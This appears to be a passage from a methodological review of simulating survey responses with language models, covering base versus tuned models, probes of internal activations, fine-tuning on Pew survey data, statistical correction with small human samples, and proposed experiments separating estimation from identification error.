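*Emulate or Estimate?* separates two tasks that other comparisons often mix. In emulation, the model answers as one respondent, and the researcher adds up many answers. In estimation, the model states the percentage of respondents who would give each answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave both tasks to three base models and their tuned counterparts, using 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. Each prompt described either no group or one of six: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

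When the models answered as respondents, base models did better in every condition, with an average total variation distance of 0.248 to 0.274, compared with 0.372 to 0.458 for the tuned models. When the models stated percentages, the tuned version was better in two pairs and slightly worse in the third. Which type does better therefore depends on the question, and this is hard to explain by what the corpus contains.

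The tuned models' answers were too alike. Pairs of their replies shared two-word sequences 8 to 14 times as much as pairs of base-model replies, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues had raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

Base models shrank the distances between the six groups to about 70% of their real size, while tuned models roughly doubled them. The rank correlation between simulated and real distances was 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for tuned ones. Six groups give only 15 distances, and four of the six are defined by party or ideology, so the result may not carry over to groups that differ less sharply.

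The comparison covers two sizes of Olmo 3. The table gives the average total variation distance, which was 0.271 for a uniform guess.

| Olmo 3 model | As individual respondents | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Base, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Tuned, 7 billion | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Tuned, 32 billion | 0.427 | 0.185 |

The larger models did worse at answering as individual respondents but better at stating percentages, both before and after tuning. A researcher who only collected individual answers would conclude that scale made simulation worse. The stated percentages suggest that the larger models had learned more about the population but expressed it less well when playing a respondent. The apparent effect of scale clearly depends on the method here, but one model family at two sizes isn't evidence of a general trend.

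Grief-Albert and colleagues found a similar reversal when they read token probabilities from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Base models beat tuned ones at every size, but the 8-billion-parameter base model did best, and the 14-billion one was close to a uniform guess. They suspect that the larger model responded more to the position of the answer options. Such a bias would make error grow with model size even though the corpus is no less informative.

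Tuning can improve average accuracy while reducing accuracy for particular groups. In all three pairs, tuning made the stated percentages more accurate for Democrats and less accurate for very conservative people, as measured by total variation. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, the error for the public as a whole fell from 0.235 to 0.175, while the error for very conservative people rose from 0.268 to 0.370. On earth mover's distance, only this model got worse for very conservative people, so the loss of accuracy for that group is less certain in the other two pairs.

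Meister and colleagues call the difference between what a model can state and what it can act out the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They measure it as the percentage increase in error when a model writes a string of 30 answers instead of stating the percentages. The increase was 21% for GPT-4, and Llama 3 and Anthropic models had larger gaps than OpenAI's models. For applications that need individual answers, Meister and colleagues recommend having the model state the percentages and a separate program draw answers from them.

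The gap also appears outside opinion surveys. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares both methods on nine tasks and finds that most general-purpose models are more accurate when they state a distribution than when researchers sample from them. Models that do well with one method mostly do well with the other, so both methods seem to draw on much the same information. But Centaur ranked second when sampled and last when asked to state the distribution, which suggests that a model's score depends on more than what it has learned about people.

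### More time to reason

If tuned models had the right information but failed to work out its implications, writing out intermediate steps before answering should help. Hu and colleagues found almost no benefit. With more reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini gained about 1 point and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about 1. Asking models to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 2 points and made no difference to DeepSeek-V3's.

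Hu and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning may hinder the simulation of quick, intuitive judgements. The models may instead lack the facts to reason from. Extra reasoning steps can combine a national total with a figure for everyone outside a subgroup, as in the earlier example where the two imply 80%. But reasoning cannot supply these figures if the training text contained neither.

The evidence is mixed, and these models date from 2025 or earlier. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about modelling the political preferences of individuals and groups in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026). The two findings may be compatible, because reasoning that helps with political positions need not help across SimBench's 20 data sets, which include jokes, gambles and moral dilemmas.

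### What follows when the base model is better

A decline after tuning is not evidence of identification failure, because the base and tuned models were pretrained on the same corpus, with the same gaps. When the 7-billion-parameter Olmo's error as a respondent rises from 0.248 to 0.372 after tuning, the extra 0.124 must come from the later training or from how the tuned model responds to the prompt.

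To show that the corpus held accurate information about a group, which tuning then suppressed, the base model must beat not only the tuned model but also a guess that ignores the corpus. Suppose a group splits 55 to 45, the base model answers 50 to 50, and the tuned model answers 90 to 10. The base model is off by 5 points and the tuned model by 35, but an answer of 50 to 50 requires no information about the group. To show that the corpus held information about differences between groups, the base model must do better than giving every group the same answer.

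The base models in *Emulate or Estimate?* barely pass the first of these tests on total variation distance, where they score close to the uniform guess's 0.271, but they clearly pass it on earth mover's distance. Their averages there are 0.415 to 0.457, against 0.582 for the uniform guess, and they beat it in 20 of 21 comparisons. They evidently learned roughly where on the scale people's answers lie, and their correlations with the real distances between groups suggest that they also learned something about group differences.

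Better elicitation may not remove the base model's own error, because an error of 0.248 could be any mixture of elicitation, estimation, identification and survey noise. The 32-billion-parameter base model's error fell from 0.274 to 0.223 just from having it state percentages, so some of its error certainly came from elicitation. The remaining 0.223 could come from missing information, poor learning or a further failure to express what the model knows, and comparing it with a tuned model can't show which.

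Researchers who plot error against scale should therefore test several ways of questioning each model and use the most accurate one at each size. Otherwise, a change in how well models' answers reflect what they have learned can look like progress or like a limit on how low error can go. They should choose the method on a separate set of questions, because choosing the lowest error on the test questions makes the result look better than it is. Even the best method tested gives only an upper estimate of the error due to missing information, since a better one may exist.

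### Reading answers from inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They usually do this with a probe, a small statistical model that predicts some quantity from those activations. If a probe predicts a group's survey answers better than the language model does, the activations must contain useful information that is missing from the model's output.

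In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026) compared models' outputs with answers recovered from inside the models for 22 demographic groups. The recovered answers matched the human distributions 52% to 66% better. This improvement was competitive with fine-tuning and took nearly 300 times less computation. They found that information about opinions appeared quickly in the middle layers, and traced its loss to the unembedding, the last step, which converts activations into a probability for each token.

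This is strong evidence that outputs understate what models have learned, but some of the improvement may come from the survey answers used to train the probe, which are new information. Suppose a model's activations reflect the opinions of people who post online, and posters are 20 points more favourable than survey respondents on every topic. On three topics, 70%, 50% and 90% of posters are in favour, compared with 50%, 30% and 70% of respondents. A probe fitted to the first two topics learns to subtract 20 points, and then predicts the third perfectly.

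The model in this example had learned that the third topic is the most popular. It had not learned that 70% of respondents favour it, and perhaps couldn't have, because the text doesn't show how posters differ from everyone else. The 20-point error came from this identification failure and was corrected by the probe's survey data, so the improvement can't all be credited to hidden knowledge.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studied Mistral-7B's answers for 169 groups defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. Replacing a group's whole description in the prompt with another group's hardly changed the answers. On average, they moved about 0.004 towards the second group's real answers, compared with a total error of about 0.37. In one example, the real answers of two age groups differed by 11 points, but the model's answers for them differed by 1.7. Mistral-7B is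 a base model, so instruction tuning can't be the only cause of such uniformity.

Inside the model, the groups were further apart, and the distances between them matched the survey data better. Robbani measured the distances between groups' activations at more than a thousand places in the network and compared them with the distances between the groups' survey answers, averaged over up to 300 questions. The rank correlation reached 0.63 at the best places, after a correction for the number of places searched. It was weakest for groups defined by race and religion, at 0.21 to 0.32.

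A probe on just one component of the network came 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers. Robbani fitted the probe to real answers from all groups but one, then predicted the group left out. Simply averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question, regardless of which group was being predicted, worked better than the probe. For groups defined by age and party, the error was 0.300 for the model's own answers, 0.211 for the best probe, and 0.133 for this average.

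The probe also barely predicted which groups would agree most with a given statement. Within single questions, the rank correlation between the predicted and real order of the groups was between −0.05 and 0.07 for the probe on the single component, and between 0.02 and 0.07 for a probe on the whole layer. For the model's own answers, it was 0.06 to 0.11. The highest correlation possible, given the survey's sampling noise, was 0.81 to 0.86. Most of what the probe added was therefore information about how people in general answer each question, rather than how groups differ.

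A model can capture how similar groups are overall and still order them poorly on each question. For example, it may have learned that young Democrats and atheists tend to think alike, and that both are far from evangelical Republicans, without having learned where any of them stand on a particular tax. Distances averaged over hundreds of questions capture overall similarity, but the estimand is a response distribution on one question, which requires knowing where the groups stand on that question.

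Robbani also tested whether the internal map influences the answers, by copying activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. The effect was clearest for groups defined by race and ideology, where the map was relatively poor. Groups with the best maps showed no significant effect after correction for multiple tests. So a model can contain a fairly accurate arrangement of groups that has little influence on its outputs. Robbani has run this test on only one model, Mistral, using its token probabilities for answer letters. The base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues questioned in free text preserved about 70% of the distances between groups, so Mistral might also show larger differences if it answered in free text.

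Other work suggests that models contain usable information about groups that their outputs obscure. Jahanparast and colleagues found features inside models that respond selectively to particular groups, and changing these features moved the outputs closer to or further from those groups' answers. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) predicts party support from internal activations and concludes that these activations contain systematic information about preferences, but its results vary with the attribute in the prompt, the party, the country and the model.

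A fairer test would give the probe and a simple statistical baseline the same survey answers, and have both predict results for groups and questions that neither has seen. If the probe ordered the groups more accurately than both the baseline and the model's own output, the extra accuracy would have to come from something the model learned in training. If it did no better than the baseline, the activations would have added no information beyond the survey answers.

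## What added human answers can settle

Survey answers improved the probes partly because they added new information, and they can improve a whole model in the same way. If older and younger people write equal numbers of posts about a policy without giving their ages, a million more such posts can't show whether 80% of older people and 40% of younger people are in favour, or the reverse. Interviewing 50 older people almost certainly can, because about 40 would be in favour in the first case and about 20 in the second.

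The interviews help because they link each opinion to a group. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* that such explicit links are rare in pre-training text. Surveys also reduce the other weaknesses of web text, and they measure the estimand directly. Labelled survey data can therefore shrink the identified set where adding anonymous text cannot, although it still omits people who refuse to take part.

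### Fine-tuning on survey answers

SubPOP's training set contains 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with the weighted response distributions of 22 American groups. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned four base models to match those distributions, using KL divergence as the loss. They tested the models on about 500 other questions from the same panel and on 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average earth mover's distance, here not divided by the length of the answer scale.

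| | Pew, prompt only | Pew, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, prompt only | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

A uniform guess had an error of 0.178 on the Pew questions, and resampling the human respondents gave 0.031. By these averages, fine-tuning cut the models' error on these questions by 32% to 40%, although Suh and colleagues put the upper figure at 46%. The smallest Llama with survey training did clearly better than a newer Llama ten times its size that had no such training.

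Not all of this gain came from new information about groups. Suh and colleagues also fine-tuned the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and its error on the Pew questions fell from 0.308 to 0.109, almost the same as the fine-tuned base model's. Before fine-tuning, the chat version's answers were much further from the survey than the base model's, although both models were pre-trained on the same corpus, so much of its gain must have come from removing elicitation error. The base models may also have gained something from learning to express information they already contained as shares of answers.

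Another possibility is that fine-tuning mostly improved the average answer. The error fell by similar proportions for all 22 groups, as one would expect if the models had learned how Americans in general answer polls. Suh and colleagues tested this by prompting the model with one group and comparing its answers with another group's. Among people, the distance between two groups' answers grows with the difference in their education. The fine-tuned model showed a similar pattern across six levels of education, although its training data covered only two, and the base model did not. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model something about group differences, or taught it to express what it had already learned. The test doesn't show whether the model beats the population-average baseline, which Suh and colleagues did not include.

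The gains extended to groups outside the training data. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama, fine-tuning closed an average of 47% of the gap between the prompting error and the human resampling error for the 22 training groups, and 43% for groups not used in training. Fine-tuning closed only 27% for people who gave their race as "other" and 30% for Orthodox Christians. Suh and colleagues suspect that the "other" category is too mixed to predict from the four racial groups in the training data.

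The same model's error fell by 67% on a survey about trust in science but by only 24% on one about guns, and none of the training surveys focused on guns. Labelled answers to old questions can narrow the range for a new question only if they indicate how the groups differ on the new one.

More survey data continued to help, but slowly. Three of the models achieved 72% to 78% of the full improvement with a random quarter of the training data. Suh and colleagues fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales and estimated that 25 times as much data would lower Mistral's error from 0.096 to 0.07. SubPOP's training set draws on 53 surveys, and Pew runs about 20 a year on this panel, so 25 times as many would take some 66 years unless researchers added other pollsters' surveys. Extended further, the same line reaches the human resampling error of 0.031 at very roughly 100,000 times the data. The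 line assumes no minimum error, so it can't show whether the error would fall that far.

The labels have to match the estimand as well, as the CultureLLM experiments with national averages showed.

### Correcting a simulation with a small sample

Researchers can also correct the model's estimate without changing the model. Suppose a model uses census records to predict the probability that each of 10,000 city residents favours a policy.

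1. The average of its 10,000 predictions is 70%.
2. A pollster asks a separate random sample of 100 residents, and 52 are in favour.
3. The model's average prediction for those same 100 people is 66%, so it is 14 points too high for them.
4. Subtracting 14 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 56%.

The estimate is higher than the poll's 52% because the model predicts less support among the 100 people polled than in the city as a whole. Its predictions imply that the sample happened to include too few of the kinds of people who support the policy.

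Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, use a general form of this correction. It can be written as

corrected estimate = ȳ + λ · (M − m),

where ȳ is the average human answer, M is the model's average prediction for the population, m is its average for the people surveyed, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The example uses λ = 1, which gives 52 + (70 − 66) = 56. If the model were 30 points too high for everyone, M and m would both rise by 30 and the estimate would stay the same. If the people surveyed are a random sample, M and m are equal on average, so the correction introduces no bias for any fixed λ, however bad the model is.

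A good model makes the estimate more precise. When the population is much larger than the sample, the best choice of λ reduces the variance from Var(y)/n to

(1 − ρ²) · Var(y)/n,

where n is the number of people surveyed and ρ is the correlation between the model's predictions and people's real answers. With a correlation of 0.35, 100 people give the same precision as about 114 would without the model.

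Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on average daily calorie intake and on two Pew questions, about living standards and the Supreme Court. Across four ways of simulating the answers, the average error before correction ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value. After correction with 100 human answers and a tuned λ, it ranged from 2.8% to 5.4%.

This is a large improvement over uncorrected simulation, but polling 100 people without a model would have achieved most of it. The simulated answers added 1% to 14% to the effective sample size, so the corrected estimates were about as precise as polls of 101 to 114 people. The tuned λ averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the method gave the simulations little weight. When Krsteski and colleagues fixed λ at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the human answers alone in every case.

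Human answers have to be divided between fine-tuning and correction. A model can reproduce answers it was trained on, so its error on the people who gave them is a poor guide to its error on others. With 1,000 answers to divide on the calorie question, Krsteski and colleagues found the lowest bias when they used 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. The guarantee also depends on random sampling. If vaccinated people are more likely to respond, the correction moves the estimate towards the respondents' vaccination rate, not the population's.

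### Fifty people in a subgroup

A correction for the whole population can make a subgroup's estimate worse. Suppose a model is 20 points too high for men and exactly right for women. Subtracting the average error of 10 points from everyone leaves men 10 points too high and women 10 points too low. Krsteski and colleagues found a milder case with calorie intake, where the error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. The error also fell in the other five subgroups they list.

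The obvious remedy is to correct each subgroup with answers from its own members. If a survey includes 50 of them and opinion is evenly divided, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points. The survey has replaced an identification problem with an estimation problem. More interviews of the same kind will now solve it, but getting the standard error down to 2 points takes 625 people. If the subgroup is 3% of the population, a pollster who interviews people at random needs about 21,000 interviews to find that many.

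The model may not help at all here. For a subgroup such as the rural Bangladeshi women, the prompt describes every member identically, so the model gives the same prediction for each of them. M then equals m, the correction term is zero, and the estimate is the average human answer. The correction can make the estimate more precise only if the prompt includes differences between people, such as their answers to other questions.

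A researcher who accepts some bias can still use the model's prediction. Suppose it is typically off by about 10 points for groups like this one, with errors in either direction. The best combination gives two thirds of the weight to the 50 interviews and one third to the model, which lowers the typical error from 7.1 points with the interviews alone to 5.8. This improvement depends on the model being as accurate for this group as for the groups where researchers measured its error, which 50 interviews can test only roughly.

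### What each kind of human data identifies

The choice of human data also depends on whether the researcher wants one answer or a combination of answers. Wu and Xiao studied this in November 2026 with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each answer option. They compared its probabilities with archived Pew surveys in which the same people answered several questions.

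If a share p of people have credit-card debt and a share q have a car loan, the share who have both must satisfy

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share with both ≤ min(p, q).

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds. Suppose 50% have card debt and 40% have a car loan. The two shares add up to less than 100%, so nobody might have both. The share with both can't exceed the 40% with a car loan, so the identified set is 0% to 40%.

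Now suppose another survey gives the figures separately for people with and without investments, each half of the population.

| | Card debt | Car loan | Possible share with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| With investments | 20% | 30% | 0–20% |
| Without investments | 80% | 50% | 30–50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 40% | 15–35% |

The totals have not changed, but the range has shrunk from 40 points to 20. To find the exact share, the researcher needs people who answered both debt questions.

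The same formula gives the earlier bounds for subgroups. If p is the share of the population that favours a policy and q is the share that belongs to a subgroup, then "both" means subgroup members who favour the policy. Dividing the bounds on their share of the population by q gives the range of possible support within the subgroup.

Wu and Xiao set out what researchers can learn from different kinds of human data. In simplified form:

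| Human data available | What they establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about the model's accuracy | Every share |
| Overall shares for two questions | The two shares, and a range for the overlap | The exact overlap |
| Each question linked to a third, in separate tables | Usually a narrower range | The exact overlap |
| All answers from the same people | The overlap, up to sampling noise | Why people answered as they did |

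Jev's answers did not make up for the missing links. In the real card-debt case, the model's probabilities implied that 16.1% of people had both kinds of debt, while the survey found 28.0%. Assuming that the two debts were unrelated once investments were known gave a closer estimate, 21.2%. That assumption had an advantage in the comparison, because Wu and Xiao gave Jev the share of people with investments but not the totals for the two debts.

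Knowing a person's earlier answer often helped Jev predict a later one, but sometimes made it exaggerate the connection between the two. Among men who said traditional values described them well, 56% thought men and women had similar abilities in the workplace, but Jev estimated 16%. The study covers 20 yes-or-no items and one version of one model, so it shows that such errors occur but not how common they are.

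### A small pilot and a set of unseen questions

*Beyond the Mean* tested how much a small pilot survey can recover. It used a 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 true and false claims about Covid-19. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 74 of these people and compared its predictions with the answers of the other 1,392.

One measure was how well the model captured the correlations between 12 personal traits, from education to scepticism, and a person's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Agreement with the human correlations was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Among conservatives it was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.65. If the pilot had the same mix of people as the rest of the survey, it included about 11 conservatives. The low score could reflect too little training data on that group, but the interval is too wide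 to infer much about the cause.

The pilot may have added little to the overall score. The same model without fine-tuning reached 0.80 when the researchers asked for one rating at a time, and the two intervals overlap. Fine-tuning on the same 74 people's answers scored only 0.60 with an output layer that wrote out the answers as text. The results therefore depended heavily on how the model produced its ratings.

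Correcting the simulations with the 74-person pilot had mixed results. On a scale from 1 to 4, the actual average rating was 2.04 for false claims and 3.13 for true ones. Four prompting methods gave quite different averages before correction, but afterwards all four were close to 2.1 and 3.1. The correction helped the least accurate method, which had started at 1.77 and 3.45. It slightly harmed the most accurate, which had started at 2.02 and 3.13, because the pilot's sampling error carries over into the corrected estimates.

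In Taiwan, *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (July 2026) tested whether models could use a person's earlier survey answers to predict their answers to new questions. The prompts gave the person's demographic traits, 28 answers from a survey about the 2024 elections, and the overall distribution of answers to each new question. Three open models then predicted the person's answers to 14 new questions.

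| Method | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Statistical model with demographic traits only | 47.0% |
| Best language model (Qwen3.5, 27 billion) | 52.1% |
| Random forest trained on other respondents | 58.3% |

In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, learned from about 960 people who had answered both sets of questions. The paper emphasises that the best language model came within about 6 points of the random forest without this training. But always giving the most common answer scores 46.6%, and the language model improved on that baseline by less than half as much as the random forest did. A 120-billion-parameter model scored 51.3%, slightly below the best 27-billion-parameter one, though the two had different developers and training text.

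The gap was widest on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, where the language models averaged 23% and the random forest 56%. The other respondents' answers evidently contained information about this question that the language models either lacked or did not express. Language models may give cautious answers on such a sensitive subject, so the result doesn't show that their training text lacked the information.

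### Good predictions and the process behind them

Some researchers object to simulation even when it predicts well. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* (2026), a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, accepts that GPT-4's simulations correlate strongly with results from hundreds of comparisons in human experiments, including some published after GPT-4's training data ended. But it argues that this correlation does not identify the process that produced the simulated results.

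The paper distinguishes three processes that could produce a simulated result: the model may retrieve a pattern from its training text, play the role that the prompt suggests, or generate the result through interactions between simulated people. Suppose simulated Democrats and Republicans discuss a policy and end up further apart. The model may have reproduced a pattern from similar discussions in its training text, each simulated person may have acted out its party label, or the exchange itself may have changed their positions. All three could give the same final distribution of opinion, but removing the party labels or changing the rules of discussion might reduce the division under one process and not under another. The paper therefore accepts simulations as forecasts and as sources of hypotheses, but not as replacements for human evidence unless researchers state and test the assumptions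 that identify the process.

A model's estimate of a subgroup's current answers can be right even if nobody has identified the process behind them. Suppose a researcher draws 60 questions at random from a large pool, surveys the subgroup on them, and finds that the model is never off by more than 10 points. Then, with 95% confidence, the model is off by more than 10 points on fewer than about 5% of the questions in the pool, whether it remembered, inferred or guessed the answers. Identifying the process still matters for explaining opinions or predicting the effect of a change.

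The 60 questions support conclusions about other questions from the same pool and about the same groups, but not about a group that nobody surveyed. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) conclude that the common practice of validating a model in one setting and then using it in another can't guarantee the absence of systematic bias in the new setting. They find that correction with human data from the new setting can provide that guarantee, if its assumptions hold.

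Simulated answers are often hardest to validate for the groups where people most want them. Hullman and colleagues cite proposals to simulate small minorities, other hard-to-reach groups and people from the past. A model's accuracy on frequently surveyed groups is a poor guide to its accuracy on these, partly because published poll results for the frequently surveyed groups may be in its training text.

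Even with human data, the wrong test can give false reassurance. Hullman and colleagues cite a test on 156 published studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A researcher who checked only the effects that were significant in people would have missed this. According to Wang, Shan and Ku, checking known group differences has a similar weakness, because a model can reproduce them from the demographic label in the prompt while ignoring the person's own answers.

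Researchers can still look for contradictions without human data. Wu and Xiao had Jev fill in simulated people's answers to two questions about race, first in one order and then in the other. The two populations differed by 11.9% of their probability, so at least one had to be about 6% or more away from the truth. But consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since a method that gave the same population in either order was 23.1% away from the survey.

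### Experiments that would separate the two limits

The most direct test of scale is to train models of increasing size on the same corpus and measure how their error in group differences changes. The 85 models trained on DCLM make this test possible, but Ziems and colleagues have so far measured only the models' total error on opinions. Even if the error in group differences levelled off, researchers would still have to rule out weak identification and poor elicitation.

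A second experiment would keep the corpus the same size but change how much of it links opinions to groups. Researchers could remove poll tables and posts whose authors describe themselves, replace them with unlabelled text on the same subjects, and train models of several sizes on each version of the corpus. If larger models recovered most of the lost accuracy on group differences, the unlabelled text must have contained much of the information. If accuracy fell by the same amount at every size, the labels were probably supplying information that the rest of the text did not.

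This experiment also needs a version of the corpus in which the group labels are shuffled between texts. A model trained on it would see the same opinions, formats and group names, but without the true links between groups and opinions. If the model still improved, that improvement could not come from information about which group holds which view.

Researchers have run parts of this experiment after pre-training. Suh and colleagues varied the amount of labelled survey data, but this also changed the total amount of fine-tuning data. Wang, Shan and Ku tried something similar to the shuffling in their prompts. They replaced a real person's demographic record with a random person's record, a census record or an invented profile. For the open models, a census record or an invented profile gave most of the benefit that the real record gave for population estimates. Comparisons between groups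 improved only with the person's own record. No published study seems to have removed or shuffled the labels in a whole pre-training corpus and then compared models of different sizes.

The cleanest test would use artificial corpora. Researchers could invent two groups, toss a coin to decide which has 80% support for a policy and which has 40%, and generate a million posts from equal numbers of authors in each group. They would repeat this for many corpora, train small and large models on each, and ask each model which group supports the policy more. If no post contains any clue to its author's group, models of any size should be right about half the time.

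Researchers could then reveal the author's group in ten of the million posts, all from the first group. About eight of those posts would be favourable in one case and four in the other, so a statistician who found them could identify the right case about nine times in ten. If small models stayed near 50% accuracy and large ones approached 90%, the small models' failure would be estimation error, since the corpus contained the answer. If even the large models stayed near 50%, researchers could fine-tune them on similar questions to check whether they had learned the answer without expressing it.

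This experiment also seems not to have been run for subgroup opinions. Wu and Xiao mention Sys1Cal-v1, a dataset for comparing a model's probabilities with answers known by construction, but it tests calibration rather than what a model can learn from a corpus with hidden groups.

An artificial corpus would show how many labelled posts a model of a given size needs. To apply the result to the Bangladeshi women, researchers would also have to search a real corpus for texts that link their opinions to their age, schooling and religion. Ziems and colleagues' count of city names in DCLM is a first step, but counting mentions of Dhaka does not show how many texts express villagers' opinions.
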